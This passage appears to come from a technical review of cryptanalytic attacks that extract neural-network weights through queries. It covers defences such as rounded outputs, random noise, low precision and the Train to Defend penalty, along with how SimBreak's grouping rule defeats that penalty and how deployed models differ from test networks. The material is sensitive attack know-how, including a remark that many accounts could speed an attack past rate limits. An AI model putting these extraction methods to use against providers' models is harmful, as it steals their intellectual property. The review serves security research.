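| 80-40-1 | 1 | 1 | Succeeds at 32, 20 and 18 bits, fails at 16 |
| 10-15-15-1 | 2 | 1 | Succeeds at 32, 16 and 8 bits, fails at 4 |

"Success" here only means that the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. The copy of the 80-40-1 network was off by 12 percent at 32 bits and 35 percent at 18 bits, and the copies of the network with two hidden layers were off by 11 to 12 percent. The experiments stop at two hidden layers. By comparison, the 2020 attack's copies were accurate to at least $2^{-23}$. An attacker continuing to a third or fourth layer needs much more precision than errors of 11 to 35 percent allow, so fine rounding may still hinder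 attacks on deep networks.

They are also inconsistent about how much rounding protects a network. They put the limit at 18 bits in one place and 16 in another. They also recommend 8 bits, although their only attack on a network with two hidden layers succeeded at that precision.

These thresholds apply only to their way of measuring slopes. An attacker can often do better by locating the inputs where the rounded answer changes. Between $x_1=3$ and $x_1=4$ on the line $x_2=0$, the small network's output is $11-2x_1$. If it returns only whole numbers, the answer changes from 5 to 4 at $x_1=3.25$ and from 4 to 3 at $x_1=3.75$. The attacker can find both points by bisection, as precisely as the inputs allow. The unrounded output falls by exactly 1 between them, over a distance of 0.5, so the slope is $-2$.

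This works only if the flat piece contains two such changes and the network calculates precisely before it rounds. Label-only attacks apply the same idea to the decision boundary. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, they reach six hidden layers.

A defender could instead add random noise to every answer. If the noise is independent and averages to zero, an attacker can repeat each query and take the mean, but making the error a thousand times smaller takes about a million repetitions of each query. Noman and colleagues discuss this defense but don't test it.

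### Low-precision arithmetic

A network that calculates in 16 bits rounds inside every layer as well as at the output. As a result, the places where its answers change don't exactly match those of the underlying piecewise affine function, so locating them more precisely doesn't necessarily help recover the weights.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* uses 16-bit arithmetic in its experiments because it is common when networks run on graphics processors. Its claim that the 64-bit attacks don't apply to such networks is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. For outputs near 3, the spacing of 16-bit numbers corresponds to $N=10$ in the students' notation, and the spacing of 32-bit numbers to $N=23$. The students' attack on networks with one hidden layer worked at about 23 bits but not at 10. The experiments of Abad and colleagues, whose estimator gained most at 32 bits, also suggest that 32-bit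 outputs still reveal a lot.

Low precision can even create new vulnerabilities. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that keep data hidden while a network processes it. These systems often use fixed-point arithmetic, in which a number that exceeds the upper limit wraps around to the lower end of the range. In signed 8-bit integers, for example, $127+1$ gives $-128$.

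The output can jump when a value wraps around, even if the activation function is smooth. Zhang and colleagues report using these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activations, at much lower precision than earlier attacks needed. Their targets include expansive networks, and they combine measurements from several points to overcome rank deficiency. Their result shows that lower precision doesn't always give more protection, though it doesn't carry over to 16-bit floating-point networks, which don't wrap around in this way.

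### Training neurons to resemble one another

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, change the weights themselves. During training they add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{usual loss}+\lambda\sum_{(j,k)}\big\|A^{(1)}_j-A^{(1)}_k\big\|^2.$$

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the first layer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes their weights together. An attacker who can't recover the first layer can't continue to the second, so protecting the first layer should be enough. The defence adds no computation when the trained network answers queries.

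Kurian and Aysu argue that neurons with similar weights switch together. If two neurons with rows $a$ and $b$ switch within the same step, the attacker measures a mixture $c_1a+c_2b$ instead of a multiple of $a$. But in their example the two rows are identical, so the mixture is $(c_1+c_2)a$, which has the right ratios. If the biases are identical too, one neuron can replace both without changing the function. The argument therefore applies only to neurons similar enough to switch together but different enough for the mixture's ratios to mislead the attacker.

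The penalty doesn't guarantee this. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function and signatures unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times lower. In one protected network the variance of the first-layer weights fell from 0.43 to 0.08, so smaller weights may account for part of the apparent similarity.

The defence stopped the existing attack. Kurian and Aysu tested it on 13 networks, 11 with two hidden layers, one with three and one with eight. They report that the attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to four hours but failed to extract any protected version within 48 hours. The defence changed the accuracy of the seven networks trained on MNIST by less than one percentage point.

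The network with eight hidden layers provides little evidence about the effect of depth. The results table lists 12,560 parameters for it, exactly the number of weights and biases in its first hidden layer ($784\times16+16$). The 3.5 hours reported for extracting the unprotected version therefore probably cover only that layer. Foerster and colleagues had spent 36 hours on the fourth layer of such a network without finishing it. Kurian and Aysu also concede that their defence doesn't improve theoretical security, since the attack still takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries.

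### Changing the grouping rule

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* examines which step of the attack had failed. The researchers took steps in 1,571 directions around each critical point of the defenders' own published networks and counted how often two or more first-layer neurons switched together. This never happened in any of the six networks with steps of up to about $3\times10^{-5}$, and it happened in at most 3.4 percent of cases with steps of $10^{-3}$, so the individual measurements were usually sound.

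The attack failed when it grouped those measurements. With 784 inputs, the original code links two partial signatures if ten of their entries agree, even if the other 774 differ. The attack then puts all connected signatures in one group, so a single false link can make it treat two neurons as one. In protected networks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, the researchers found 83, 337, 12,338 and 50,074 false links, affecting every first-layer neuron, compared with none in unprotected networks of the same widths.

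Their replacement rule, SimBreak, finds the factor that best aligns two signatures across all the entries they share, then divides the remaining difference by the length of the first signature. For example, a rule that requires three matching entries would join $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(1,2,3,9)$. The best factor for the second vector is about 0.53, which leaves a mismatch of 35 percent, so SimBreak keeps them apart. It also compares the biases using the same factor.

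With this change, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0 to 100 percent in all six protected networks. Four of them had two hidden layers, one had three and one had eight. The largest relative error was $2^{-22.27}$, or about $2\times10^{-7}$. The attack used only about 27 to 200 critical points per network.

This defeats the defence at the step it was meant to block, but the researchers didn't recover signs or later layers. Similar neurons could still make later layers harder to recover. Suppose two active first-layer neurons have the rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,1.04)$. Measurements along the two input axes then give equations for the next layer whose left sides are $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1+1.04\,w_2$, the nearly dependent pair whose condition number was about 102. Training neurons to resemble one another may therefore amplify numerical errors in the second layer, even after the attacker has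 recovered the first. Neither paper measures this effect.

### What separates the experiments from deployed models

A failed attack shows only that one program didn't succeed within its time limit, so the failure of today's attacks on a deeper network doesn't prove that its weights are safe. The protected networks resisted for 48 hours until someone changed the grouping rule. Given the correct earlier layers, Liu and colleagues recovered most of an eighth layer similar to one where the older attack had found nothing.

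Deployed models also differ from the test networks in ways unrelated to depth. Researchers have tried to overcome some of these differences, while others are only presumed to protect the models.

| Attacks usually assume | A deployed model may have | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | Partial: Abad and colleagues estimate weights at 32 and 16 bits |
| Full numerical outputs | Rounded outputs or labels only | Tested, with complete label-only attacks on up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons |
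| Known layer widths | A secret architecture | Tested: Shen and colleagues infer the widths |
| Small fully connected networks | Large convolutional networks or Transformers | Partial: some layers or isolated blocks |
| Any real numbers as inputs | Only valid images or text | Presumed to protect |
| Unlimited queries | Fees, rate limits and monitoring | Presumed to protect |

The gap is especially wide for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) targets one type of internal block, separated from the rest of the model. An attacker who can only query a complete language model can't choose the numbers that enter a block inside it. The paper also describes a separate line of work on Transformers that recovers the output layer rather than internal weights.

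Restricting inputs could seriously hinder an attack even on a small network. If each pixel can take only 256 values between 0 and 1, the smallest change to one pixel is about 0.004, so the attacker can't bisect along an arbitrary line. Changing several pixels together can adjust a neuron's value more finely, but the attacker would need a different search to find suitable combinations.

Query limits would slow the attacks. At 1,000 queries per second, the roughly 296 million queries that Liu and colleagues needed for their narrow MNIST network would take about three and a half days. The 106 billion queries for a label-only attack on six hidden layers would take more than three years. An attacker with many accounts could work faster. The provider might also detect the attack, because its queries cluster around kinks and look nothing like ordinary images.
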